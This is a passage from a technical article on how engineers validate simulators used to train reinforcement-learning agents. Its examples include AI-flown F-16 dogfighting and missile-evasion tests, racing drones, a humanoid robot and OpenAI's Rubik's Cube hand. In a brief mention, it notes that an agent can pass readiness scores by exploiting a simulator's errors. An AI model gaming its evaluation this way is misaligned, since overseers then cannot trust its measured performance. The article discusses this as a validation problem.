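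| No structural limits in early simulations (Air & Space Forces Magazine) | Rules of safe flight | Added limits before flight |
| Simulated opponents in the first flights (DARPA) | Opponent | Flew against a human in September 2023 |
| Opponent's data in place of sensor readings (Search) | Sensing | Left for later programs |

Only the third row describes a specific fault in an agent's flying that people noticed in the air. The opponent row is also incomplete as evidence, because Shield AI says that its engineers and the test pilots discussed how well the agent responded to unpredictable opponents but doesn't say what they concluded. Heron's agent had trained against a league of 102 other agents before it faced Banger, and such a varied league may prepare a policy well for human opponents. The September 2023 flights could have tested this, but the program has released no results that would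 show whether it does.

### Operational F-16s and models that estimate their own uncertainty

DARPA's next program, AI Reinforcements (AIR), reintroduces sensing and uncertainty. It focuses on combat between groups of aircraft too far apart to see each other. According to DARPA's *AIR* program page, one of its two technical goals is to create fast, accurate models that "capture uncertainty and automatically improve with more data". Such a model might predict a range of possible positions for an opponent instead of a single one.

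Engineers can check this kind of model's uncertainty estimates, which a single prediction doesn't provide. If the model gives a 90% range for the opponent's position, the real position should fall inside that range about 90% of the time, including in the states the policy visits most. The walking robot's learned simulator failed a similar test badly. DARPA has not published results of such a test for AIR.

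The program's aircraft are F-16s with a kit called VENOM, which lets software use the flight controls and sensors without changes to the jet's core software. These aircraft began flying in June 2026 to check the modifications, and an agent first controlled one in July, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). On 16 July, DARPA (2026) announced the agent's flight, which took place at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A test pilot took off, handed control to the agent, and took back control to land.

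Brigadier General James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School during the ACE flights and later managed AIR, told Aerospace America that the VENOM aircraft has the same dynamics as the rest of the fleet and that its agents must use the same sensors. Flights in it should therefore be better evidence about an ordinary F-16 than flights in an aircraft imitating one. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) mentions a contract to install a radar in the X-62A too.

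Real sensors add many conditions to the state. According to Search, radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, infrared cameras can lose a target against the sky, and equipment varies even between versions of the same fighter. Without satellite positioning, an aircraft's estimate of its own position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At that rate, the error would be at least about 2,400 feet after half an hour. The aircraft's radar would still measure an opponent's relative position directly, but a position passed on by a wingman could be thousands of feet off. A simulator that gives both aircraft their exact positions would never produce that error.

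Valpiani's plan starts with dogfights, then moves to one-on-one fights at growing distances, and then to two-on-two and four-on-four fights. The number of pairs of aircraft whose relative position matters rises from one in a one-on-one fight to 28 in a four-on-four fight. Covering the states of a single dogfight was already difficult, so the later stages will need a way to choose which combinations to test in flight. Patrick Highland, who took over the program in the summer of 2026, also described a progression from one aircraft to several in an interview for Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*.

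### Which results are public

The published figures on the test campaign cover the number of flights, the closest head-on pass, the amount of software changed and the absence of safety takeovers in the dogfights. They show that the team could fly learned policies without an accident and change them quickly. Hefron said the purpose was to show that such tests could be done safely, and the figures are good evidence of that.

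The program has not disclosed how often the agents beat the human-flown F-16, and Hefron cited classification as the reason. The closest thing to a public result is a remark that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, made in December 2023 after a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed fighters. DefenseScoop quotes him as saying the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He gave no numbers, and it is unclear from the quotation whether he meant real or simulated flights.

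Shield AI has published two thresholds its agents had to meet to show they were ready for live flight. They had to kill the opponent in more than 90% of fights they started with an advantage, and die in fewer than 10% of those they started at a disadvantage. These are useful minimum standards for an agent, but they cannot validate the simulator that produces the scores, because an agent can pass by exploiting the simulator's errors.

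Even the win rate against a human would be weak evidence of the simulator's accuracy. The most important missing figure is the simulator's error in each state the policy visits, such as how far its predictions for the next second differ from the real flight at each combination of speed and angle of attack, along with how often the policy flies at that combination. No public account of ACE or AIR gives this, or even an average error over all states. Engineers may well have calculated it. DARPA says that the December 2022 flights provided "invaluable live-flight data", and AFRL describes using flight data to improve the vehicle models, which normally involves measuring their errors.

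Some X-62A test results are public. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights in September 2024 that tested software for keeping the aircraft within safety limits. A human pilot flew the aircraft and, in some of the tests, deliberately tried to break the limits. The software passed all 14 test points. For ACE, the Air Force could publish relative errors without revealing how well an F-16 turns. It could state, for example, that the simulator's one-second error was six times larger in hard turns than in level flight, and give the share of time each policy spent in both. Outsiders could then judge whether the simulator was accurate in the conditions the policies flew in.

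## Correcting a simulator with the policy's own flights

The X-62A team used flight data to improve its vehicle models but published no details. Two robotics teams, one working with racing drones and the other with a humanoid robot, have described the same kind of correction in full. Both trained a policy in a simulator, ran it on the real machine, measured the simulator's error along that run, corrected the simulator and retrained the policy in it.

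This loop collects data in the states the policy visits, so it directly addresses poor coverage. It is less clear whether the loop also validates the simulator, because retraining changes the states the policy visits.

### Why one fixed dataset can fail

Control engineers had long fitted a model, tested the resulting controller, and collected more data where it performed badly. In 2012, Ross and Bagnell analysed what this loop guarantees. They began with the alternative of fitting the simulator once to a fixed dataset.

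Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy in that simulator and $\pi'$ any other policy. With rewards in place of the costs that Ross and Bagnell used, their result is

$$V_{\text{real}}(\pi') - V_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) \le (C_{\hat\pi} + C_{\pi'})\, B\, e_\mu, \qquad B = \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $e_\mu$ is the average total variation error on the fixed data, and $C$ is a policy's concentrability coefficient, its largest density ratio.

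$C_{\pi'}$ is unavoidable, because training cannot be expected to match a policy that spends its time where there are few data. The drawback of a fixed dataset is the other coefficient, $C_{\hat\pi}$. Nobody knows which states $\hat\pi$ will visit until it has been trained, so the data have to suit every policy that training might produce. Spreading the data evenly is often the best option, but then the coefficients grow with the number of states and actions. If the data come from flying an existing policy instead, $C_{\hat\pi}$ can be infinite, and the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the old one.

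More data of the same kind may not help. In the earlier two-region example, imagine that the simulator's equations are too simple to be accurate both in ordinary flight and near the stall, so engineers must choose between two settings of its parameters:

| | Error in ordinary flight | Error near the stall | Average on the old data | Average on an equal mix of old data and the dogfight policy's visits |
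|---|---|---|---|---|
| First setting | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.016 | 0.071 |
| Second setting | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.047 |

The old data favour the first setting however many flights they include. Adding the policy's own flights reverses the choice.

### Mixing exploration data with the policy's own data

Ross and Bagnell proposed collecting half of each round's data from a fixed exploration distribution and half by running the current policy. Engineers then refit the simulator to all the data collected so far and train the next policy. The method is a version of DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and others had developed for imitating experts.

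The reason for using half of each follows from the simulation lemma. The current policy $\pi$ scores at least as well in the simulator as any other policy $\pi'$, because training optimised it there. So $\pi'$ can do better in reality only if the simulator overrates $\pi$ or underrates $\pi'$. The first mistake is at most $B e_\pi$, where $e_\pi$ is the average error over the current policy's visits. The second is at most $B\, C_{\pi'} e_\mu$, where $\mu$ is now the exploration distribution. Since $C_{\pi'}$ is never below 1,

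$$V_{\text{real}}(\pi') - V_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le B\,(e_\pi + C_{\pi'} e_\mu) \le 2\, C_{\pi'} B \cdot \frac{e_\pi + e_\mu}{2}.$$

The last fraction is the average error on the half-and-half mixture, and the coefficient $C_{\hat\pi}$ no longer appears. The remaining coefficient is small if the exploration data come from states that good policies visit, for example from an expert's flights.

Engineers can collect the current policy's data only after they have fitted the simulator that produced that policy, so the full guarantee covers an average over many rounds. It requires a "no-regret" fitting method, one whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single simulator chosen in hindsight. The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to one picked at random from it. It covers the last policy only if the states that successive policies visit settle into a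 small region, which Ross and Bagnell do not promise.

The method can still fail if no available simulator fits the combined data, but engineers would see the large error and know they need better equations. With a fixed dataset, they may not see any such error.

Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. It had to hover despite random forces, and in one version its commands also took effect a step late. They tried three sources of exploration data: random points near the desired trajectory, an expert controller, and the same controller with noise added. The iterative method learned to hover well with all three. Fitting once to a fixed dataset worked with only one of these sources in each version.

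An earlier iterative method, which used the expert's data only in the first round, improved for a while and then plateaued. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of further exploration. If an early simulator wrongly predicts that a certain turn ends in a stall, the policy avoids the turn, so its flights provide no data to correct the prediction, and the error can persist through every later round.

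### Fifty seconds of flight for a racing drone

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions around a 75-metre lap with seven gates. Swift estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors. At high speed the images blurred and the estimate drifted, so a neural network that detected the gates helped correct it.

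The simulator was already detailed, with a model of the battery's voltage and an aerodynamic model based on flights on the race track itself. The team first trained a policy in this simulator for about 50 minutes. They then flew it on the real track, using external cameras (motion capture) to give it its exact position, and recorded three runs totalling about 50 seconds.

The team used these runs to fit two residual models, which predict the difference between the simulator and reality and leave the original simulator in place. The dynamics residual corrects the drone's acceleration. For each simulated state and thrust command, it uses the errors at the five most similar recorded moments, out of 800 to 1,000. The perception residual describes how far the drone's own estimates of position, velocity and attitude differed from the motion-capture measurements. These errors varied randomly, so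 the team modeled them with Gaussian processes, which give a range of plausible errors from which training could draw a different pattern of drift each time. Fine-tuning the policy in the corrected simulator took a fifth as many simulated steps as the original training.

The dynamics residual is less reliable when the new policy flies differently from the recorded flights. It always uses the five nearest recorded moments, even if the closest is from a completely different manoeuvre, and gives no indication that they are far away.

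Swift won 15 of its 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also flew the fastest race, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and only two were due to being slower. Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, even when it had a safe lead.

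To find out how much the corrections mattered, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with three alternatives: a policy trained only in an idealised simulator, a policy trained with random variations, and a controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All of them completed the track under ideal conditions. When the team made either the aerodynamics or the drone's position estimates more realistic, none of the alternatives could finish a lap, while Swift slowed only slightly. The alternatives improved when they received the same model of perception errors, but only Swift reliably completed the track.

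This comparison favours Swift, because the simulated perception errors in the test came from the same Gaussian processes used in its training. The test shows that Swift could handle that model of the errors, but not that the model was accurate. The real races are better evidence that the whole system worked, though on their own they don't separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of the detailed simulator.

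### Drone racing without motion capture

A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned external tracking at every stage, so teams could not measure errors the way Swift's team had. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning drone, which used a single camera and completed two laps of an 11-gate track in 16.56 seconds. The drone beat three human champions in a knockout tournament, although none of the three recorded a finishing time against it.

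The team still used the drone's own flights to correct its perception. The camera sat on a flexible mount, and crashes changed its angle. After a crash or repair, the team flew a cautious policy around the track and compared where the gates appeared in the images with where they should have appeared given the drone's estimated position. They then adjusted the assumed camera angles until the two sets of gates overlapped as much as possible. This method requires knowing only the size and position of the gates.

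For the dynamics, Bahnam and colleagues relied on training with widely varied parameters (see the next section). Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates were less reliable because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the camera-based position estimates. The control network had trained without simulated vision, as co-author Guido de Croon explained in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. Swift's perception residual addressed this kind of error, but fitting it required motion capture.

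The next championship, in January 2026, was closer. The fastest autonomous lap took 12.032 seconds, according to the organisers' press release on ITWeb, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). But the human champion, MinChan Kim, beat the team that set that lap in a best-of-nine final. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that the score was 4–4 when the autonomous drone hit a gate in the last race. A researcher on the losing team told the newspaper that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and turbulence from a nearby drone can affect the sensors and make the drone lose control. A residual model fitted to solo flights would not capture this turbulence, however accurate it was on those flights.

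A few months earlier, the Abu Dhabi institute behind that team had listed better transfer from simulation to reality as an open research question in *On Your Own* (2025).

### Correcting a humanoid's actions

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, trained a 1.35-metre humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to imitate movements from videos of people. Their method corrects the command that enters the simulator instead of the motion that comes out. If $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator and $\Delta$ the learned correction, the corrected simulator is

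$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

For example, if the real leg motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the correction learns to reduce the leg commands, and the simulated robot fails to jump just as the real one does.

Reinforcement learning trains the correction. The simulated robot starts in a recorded real state and receives the recorded command plus the correction. The reward rises as the next simulated state gets closer to the recorded next state, and falls as the correction gets larger. The team then freezes the correction and retrains the policy in the corrected simulator. The real robot runs the retrained policy without the correction, because the correction imitates how the real motors already behave.

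Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded movements. The motors overheated during the most demanding movements, and two robots broke, so Gao and colleagues corrected only the four ankle joints, for which 100 recorded movements were enough. They chose the ankles partly because a mechanical linkage there is hard to simulate.

The paper reports the improvement on two real movements. For a kick, which was in the training data, the average error in the position of the robot's body parts fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres, or 18%. For a one-legged celebration that was not in the data, it fell from 159 to 112 millimetres, or 30%. Errors in posture, measured without regard to where the robot is standing, fell by 8% and 14%. The paper's headline reduction of up to 52.7% is larger than any of these.

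The result on the new movement suggests that the correction captured something general about the ankles. But the real-robot test compared the retrained policy with the policy before any retraining. In a separate test between two simulators, retraining with random noise added to the commands also reduced errors, though by less than the learned correction did. Some of the improvement on the real robot may therefore have come from additional training under disturbed conditions.

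Gao and colleagues also compared four approaches using a second simulator in place of reality. They replayed recorded commands for one second and measured the error, then retrained policies and tested them on the hardest movements:

| Correction | Posture error in replay | Position error in replay | Success on hard movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 mm | 80.8 mm | 100% |
| Adjusted masses and motor settings | 41.5 mm | 77.6 mm | 100% |
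| Learned correction to the next state | 21.5 mm | 68.1 mm | 66.7% |
| Learned correction to the action | 22.9 mm | 37.9 mm | 100% |

Correcting the next state halved the posture error in replay. However, policies retrained with that correction failed a third of the time, while those without any correction always succeeded. Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting, with errors that grew over time. Correcting the action instead probably does less harm in unfamiliar states, because the simulator's physics still computes the next state. But it cannot reproduce a difference that no motor command could cause, such as a gust of wind during a jump.

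### Where the retrained policy goes

When engineers correct an error in the simulator, the policy can no longer earn undeserved reward from it, so the retrained policy may exploit a different, uncorrected error.

In a continuation of the invented dogfight, split the region near the stall into slow turns and rapid pitch-ups, each with an error of 0.30. The first policy mostly makes slow turns, so engineers collect data on those and reduce the error there to 0.05. The retrained policy then switches to pitch-ups:

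| | Ordinary flight | Slow turns | Rapid pitch-ups | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy's visits, original simulator | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.126 |
| First policy's visits, corrected simulator | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.031 |
| Retrained policy's visits, corrected simulator | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.101 |

The correction reduces the average error by 75% for the first policy, but the error for the policy that will fly next is only 20% lower than it was at the start. An engineer could detect the shift before the next flight by comparing the states the two policies visit in simulation. The density ratio for pitch-ups is 0.30/0.02 = 15.

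The shift can also be small. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the corrected policy, this time with only its onboard sensors, fitted new residuals to that flight and retrained again. In simulation, the two retrained policies' lap times differed by 0.02 seconds and their distances from the gate centres by 0.09 metres on average. This is probably an easy case, because a fixed track leaves a fast drone few alternatives, while a dogfighting policy has many more ways to win and an opponent that responds to them.

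### Holding back whole flights

Engineers need to test a correction on flights they did not use to fit it, as the Pentagon's manual also requires. As with the coverage measures, holding back random moments from every flight is not enough. Swift's dynamics data contained a sample roughly every twentieth of a second. If an engineer held back a random fifth of the samples, about 96% of those held back would still have an immediate neighbour from the same flight in the fitting data. A model that bases its correction on the five most similar moments could do well on this test even if it had learned only the peculiarities of those three flights.

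Holding back single laps is better, but laps from one flight share the same battery and camera calibration, so engineers should hold back whole flights and choose them before looking at the results. With three flights, they could fit the correction to two and test it on the third, then repeat this until each flight has been tested once.

The number of flights also limits the precision much more than the number of time steps does. If $n$ flights each contain $m$ steps, and errors within a flight have a correlation of $\rho$, the data are worth about

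$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent samples. Five one-minute flights at 50 steps a second contain 15,000 steps. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about 50.

The held-back flights still come from the old policy. To validate the corrected simulator for the retrained policy, engineers have to fly that policy and calculate the simulator's errors on the new flights before changing either the simulator or the policy.

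Repeatedly using the same held-back flights to choose between corrections gradually turns those flights into fitting data. For example, if ten corrected simulators all have a true average error of 0.10, and the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest of the ten measurements will average about 0.07. The chosen simulator's error will then look about 30% lower than it is. Measuring that error on a final set of flights that played no part in the choice avoids this bias.

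### What repeated rounds can establish

If successive policies visit nearly the same states and the simulator's errors on new flights stay small, engineers have good evidence that the simulator is accurate where the current policy flies. Visiting the same states is not enough by itself, because policies can keep avoiding a good manoeuvre that performs worse in the simulator than in reality, as in the stalled helicopter experiment, or keep using a flawed one that the simulator's equations cannot reproduce.

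Repeated rounds provide much less evidence about rare accidents. Suppose a test program makes 50 flights, ten in each of five rounds, without an accident. If one unchanged policy had made all 50, the 95% upper confidence limit on its accident rate would be 5.8% per flight. But the final policy made only ten of them, so its limit is 26%. Pooling the rounds is reasonable only if retraining barely changed the policy's behaviour, including in the situations where accidents are likely.

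The program could instead use 20 flights for two rounds of correction and then fly the final policy 30 times without changing it. If those 30 flights are also free of accidents, the limit falls to 9.5%, and all of them can serve as validation data for the simulator. But engineers would have to stop correcting the simulator earlier. They would also have to choose the starting conditions for those flights, because they would learn little about the hard fights from flying the easiest ones 30 times.

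## Can domain randomization replace validation?

Correcting a simulator with the policy's own flights takes flying time, and engineers may have to repeat it each time they retrain the policy. With domain randomization, they try to avoid this work by training one policy across many versions of a simulator, varying parameters such as drag and mass at random. They hope the policy will also work on the real machine.

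### One policy for many simulated aircraft

In an invented example, a fighter is closing on its opponent at 200 feet per second, about 120 knots, and must stop closing before it comes within 1,000 feet. In the standard simulator, cutting thrust slows the fighter by 10 feet per second each second, and the command takes effect after a tenth of a second. Da and colleagues point out that many simulators leave out such delays.

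The engineers doubt these figures, so they let drag vary by 20% either way, mass by 10% either way, and the delay between 0 and 0.2 seconds. At the start of each simulated flight, the program draws one value from each range and keeps it until the end, without revealing it to the policy. If $k_D$ and $k_m$ multiply the standard drag and mass, and $\tau$ is the delay, the fighter needs a distance of

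$$d = \frac{200^2}{2 \times 10\,k_D/k_m} + 200\,\tau$$

to stop closing.

| Version | Drag | Mass | Delay | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 s | 2,020 ft |
| Slowest to stop | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 s | 2,790 ft |
| Quickest to stop | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 s | 1,500 ft |

A policy trained only in the standard version cuts thrust 2,020 feet before the limit, and in the slowest version it overshoots the limit by 770 feet. A fixed rule that works in every version has to cut thrust 2,790 feet before the limit, which leaves the fighter 770 feet further back than necessary in the standard version.

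A policy with memory can do better by cutting thrust early, observing how much speed the vehicle loses in the first second, and restoring some thrust if it is slowing too quickly. The policy cannot distinguish extra drag from lower mass this way, because only the ratio of drag to mass affects the deceleration, but it doesn't need to for this manoeuvre.

### Why accuracy might not matter

If the policy works in every version of the simulator, engineers don't need to know which version is right, only that the real drag is within 20% of the standard value. When random measurement error dominates, establishing this takes about a sixteenth as many flights as measuring drag to within 5%. Some parameters have no single accurate value anyway, since an aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel and no two airframes are identical.

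The method also has a good practical record. The drone that won the 2025 Abu Dhabi race trained with widely varied parameters. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports an especially large effect in an OpenAI project, where a neural network estimated the cube's orientation from camera images. After training on rendered images without random variation, the network's average error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, about as bad as guessing. After training with varied lighting, colours and camera positions, its average error was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

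### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, derived conditions under which this reasoning holds. They treat the simulator as a family of $M$ versions. One of them is reality, but nobody knows which. Domain randomization finds the policy $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ with the highest average score over the family. A policy's shortfall $G_m$ is the best score any policy could achieve in version $m$ minus that policy's own score there.

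Suppose some other strategy $\hat\pi$ has a shortfall of at most $C$ in every version. Since $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ has the highest average score, its shortfalls cannot add up to more than those of $\hat\pi$. No shortfall is negative, so the one in reality cannot exceed the total:

$$G_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{DR}}) \le \sum_{m=1}^{M} G_m(\pi_{\text{DR}}) \le \sum_{m=1}^{M} G_m(\hat\pi) \le MC.$$

Chen and colleagues construct a strategy with a small $C$. It first tries actions whose results differ between versions, rules out the versions that don't match, and then acts optimally in the one that remains. If every two versions differ clearly somewhere, the shortfall grows only with a power of the logarithm of the task's length. If some versions are nearly alike, another strategy keeps the shortfall's growth close to the square root of the length. A task 100 times as long then has roughly ten times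 the total shortfall, or a tenth as much per step. In the worst case, no policy can improve on square-root growth.

A policy trained with domain randomization will lose little per step on a long task if one of the simulated versions matches reality and the policy can use its history to adapt. Without memory, the policy cannot learn from its experiments, and in the worst case its loss per step does not shrink as the task gets longer.

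The theory also requires that the system can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. A mechanical arm can always move back, but a fighter that pulls hard near the ground to find out how much lift it has may crash before it can use the result. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the task, which makes the guarantee worthless.

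### Continuous parameters and noisy sensors

Drag and mass vary continuously, so the chance of drawing exactly the real values is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore use the probability of drawing values near the real ones, and the main part of their bound is inversely proportional to it. If "near" means within a particular tenth of each range, that probability is one in 1,000 for three parameters and one in 10 billion for ten. Widening the ranges makes them more likely to contain the real values but weakens the guarantee. Doubling all ten ranges without changing what counts as near divides the probability by 1,024.

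In *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) criticise this dependence because, they argue, a draw is rarely likely enough to land near reality when the parameters are continuous. They extend the theory to policies that receive only noisy observations, but for a different training method, robust adversarial training. This method minimises the largest shortfall in any version of the simulator instead of maximising the average score, so the bound does not depend on how often training draws a version near reality. The shortfall again grows roughly with the square root of the task's length, and the policy needs only a short recent history to adapt.

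This result still requires the real system to belong to the family of simulators, and it assumes that the dynamics are linear and the real system is stable without control. Hu and colleagues leave nonlinear systems to future work. Their extension to partial observation is therefore not a guarantee for domain randomization itself, and it doesn't cover nonlinear flight near the stall, where a fighter policy would need a guarantee most.

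A newer variant fits the parameter distribution to recorded data from the real system. This should make simulators close to the real system more likely to be sampled, but *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) also assumes that some parameter setting matches the real system.

### A stall missing from every version

In a hypothetical simulator, the lift coefficient, which measures lift independently of speed and air density, is proportional to angle of attack. The nominal slope is 0.08 per degree, and training varies it by 20% either way. The real wing stalls at a little over 15 degrees, but the simulator has no equation for stall.

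| Angle of attack | Lift coefficient across all versions | Real wing |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.32 to 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 10° | 0.64 to 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 15° | 0.96 to 1.44 | 1.15 |
| 20° | 1.28 to 1.92 | 1.10 |
| 25° | 1.60 to 2.40 | 0.90 |

Up to 15 degrees, the real lift falls within the range covered by the randomized versions, but at 25 degrees every version gives far too much lift. Widening the range of slopes doesn't fix this. A slope of 0.036 per degree gives the correct lift coefficient of 0.90 at 25 degrees, but only 0.36 at 10 degrees, where the real value is 0.80. In every version, pulling up harder increases lift, whereas in reality it reduces lift beyond the stall, so training across even a million versions would teach the policy the same wrong response.

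Giving the policy memory can make this problem worse. After flying at 10 degrees, the policy can correctly estimate a lift slope of 0.08 per degree, but its training then favors actions suited to a lift coefficient of 2.0 at 25 degrees. Engineers could add a stall with a random starting angle and severity to the simulator, but they must first know that the stall matters and roughly what form it takes.

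The OpenAI team recognised that its method could not randomize effects the simulator did not model. As a partial remedy, the team used a neural network, with new random weights for each episode, to generate disturbances to the hand's commands and forces on the cube's parts. Because the disturbances depended on the positions of the fingers and the cube, they could imitate some missing physics. In transfer between simulators, this worked better than training a network to choose disruptive disturbances. But random weights are unlikely to produce a loss of lift that begins at 15 degrees and does not affect ordinary flight. Such disturbances probably make a policy more cautious in general, which may or may not keep it away from a stall.

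### Randomization changes where the policy goes

Coverage measured for the policy trained in the standard version doesn't apply to the policy that cuts thrust 770 feet earlier, which spends more time at long range and low closing speed. If this second policy also tests how the aircraft responds, it will make small changes in thrust or attitude that neither a test pilot nor the first policy made.

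The policy also visits different states in different versions of the simulator. In a low-drag version, the aircraft loses less speed in a hard turn, so the policy may turn hard more often. An average over all versions can hide poor coverage in one of them, just as an average over opponents can. Engineers who don't know which version the real aircraft resembles should therefore report the least favourable figure from any version.

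### The Rubik's Cube hand

OpenAI's Rubik's Cube robot hand was the best-known demonstration of domain randomization in 2019. An existing program computed the solution, and a learned policy carried out the moves with the five-fingered hand. The policy could either turn the top face or flip the cube to bring another face to the top. It trained entirely in simulation, on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience.

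The team used automatic domain randomization, which starts from one simulator calibrated to the real hand and widens the parameter ranges as the policy improves. The program repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its range and runs the policy. It widens that range if the policy averages at least 20 successful moves and narrows it if the average is 10 or fewer. By the end, the simulated cube's mass ranged from 36 to 158 grams and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

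Akkaya and colleagues varied gravity widely in simulation, even though its strength in the laboratory was known. The wide range forced the policy to adapt, and there is good evidence that it did. In simulation, a flip took about 5.6 seconds at the start of a trial and about 4 seconds later on. When they erased the policy's memory during a trial, the next flip took longer again.

On the real hand, a trial required 43 moves, equivalent to solving a fully scrambled cube. The best policy completed all 43 moves in two of ten trials and at least half the moves in six. With only ten trials, the 95% interval for the 20% success rate is about 3% to 56%. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When cameras estimated the angles instead, the policy completed half the moves in two trials and never finished.

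A simpler task, turning a plain block to a requested orientation, allows a comparison of simulated and real scores. The maximum score was 50 successes in a row. The table gives averages over 500 simulated trials and ten real ones.

| Training | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

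The first two policies did about equally well across the randomized simulators, but on the real hand one did five times as well as the other. The simulated tests used the hand-chosen ranges, so they tested the first policy on the simulator versions it had trained in. Among policies with automatic ranges, simulated and real scores rose together. Still, a policy could have a high average score over many simulators and fail almost completely on the real hand.

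Better physics also helped a great deal. The last two joints of each finger move together, and the original simulator bent them by roughly equal amounts, but on the real hand the segment nearer the palm bends first. The team discovered this through open-loop validation, then added the missing tendons and pulleys to the simulator and calibrated its joint parameters. On a simplified cube, a policy trained in the improved simulator averaged 14.3 face turns in ten real trials, compared with 4.8 for one trained in the original. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new tendons from that of the calibration, but it does show that checking the simulator against the real hand was still useful. The cube itself was much harder to model, so the team accepted a rough match and relied on randomization.

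Since then, much of the work has gone into choosing what to vary and by how much. According to Da and colleagues, too much variation can make training unstable. A more recent framework for camera-based policies increases the difficulty gradually. The teams behind the Swift racing drone and the humanoid robot in the previous section replaced part of the guesswork with corrections fitted to real motion, and Swift did better in simulation than a policy trained only with random variations.

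### Have Remy's missile-evasion flights

In a 2025 project called Have Remy, the US Air Force Test Pilot School and Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, tested whether agents trained in simplified, randomized simulations could evade missiles in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that DARPA's dogfighting agents had flown earlier. Lockheed Martin disclosed the project in February 2026.

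Two participants from the Air Force and one from Lockheed Martin told Aerospace America that Lockheed developed dozens of agents and moved the best ones from low-fidelity to medium- and high-fidelity simulators. At least five agents then flew on about half a dozen live flights in autumn 2025. During a flight, the crew chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and the agent took control and reacted to a simulated missile. A run ended when the agent evaded the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit.

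First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, said the hope was that real-world dynamics would be "some intersection of all the domain randomizations" used in training. That is close to the central assumption of Chen and colleagues' theory. The flights tested this assumption only for the aircraft because the missile was still simulated, so they could not reveal errors in how the simulator represented a real missile's motion or its seeker. Kohler reports that the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to intercept an airborne target in April 2026, as part of a different program.

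The agents mostly flew as expected, for example by rolling upside down and pulling, or by weaving. Once, however, to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose away, and the negative g lifted the crew out of their seats. A pilot planning validation flights might not have included that manoeuvre. The simulator therefore also needs to be accurate under negative g, at least for that agent.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and "robust sim-to-real transfer". An even split among five agents would give each about 20 test points. If one unchanged version of an agent passed 20 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would still be 14%. The company also says its engineers changed agents within hours during the campaign, so some versions may have flown fewer test points. According to The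 Aviationist, it is unclear whether the project repeated the cycle of training and flying or went through it once.

Neither the company nor the participants have given an evasion rate. The participants said the aim was not to evade every missile, because some scenarios made that impossible. They agreed that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight. The head of Skunk Works told Defense One (2026) that in one test the aircraft reacted to the missile warning in a tactically appropriate way without pilot action. All these judgements come from people involved in the project. They are credible evidence that the agents could control a real aircraft and produce recognisable evasive manoeuvres, but outsiders cannot tell how closely the flights matched the simulations without published error figures.

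### A robust policy's success says little about the simulator

In the invented example of approaching an opponent, the cautious policy cuts thrust 2,790 feet before the limit. If it succeeds on a real aircraft, engineers learn only that the aircraft needs no more than 2,790 feet. Every simulator version in the family meets that condition, so the success doesn't help engineers choose between them. In general, engineers learn less about which simulator is right from the success of a policy that tolerates more differences between simulators.

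Engineers can learn much more from the recording of a flight than from its result. If the aircraft slows by 8 feet per second every second, they can rule out most combinations of drag and mass, whether or not the approach succeeds. To validate the simulator, they should therefore keep the full recording of each flight and compare it with the simulator's predictions.

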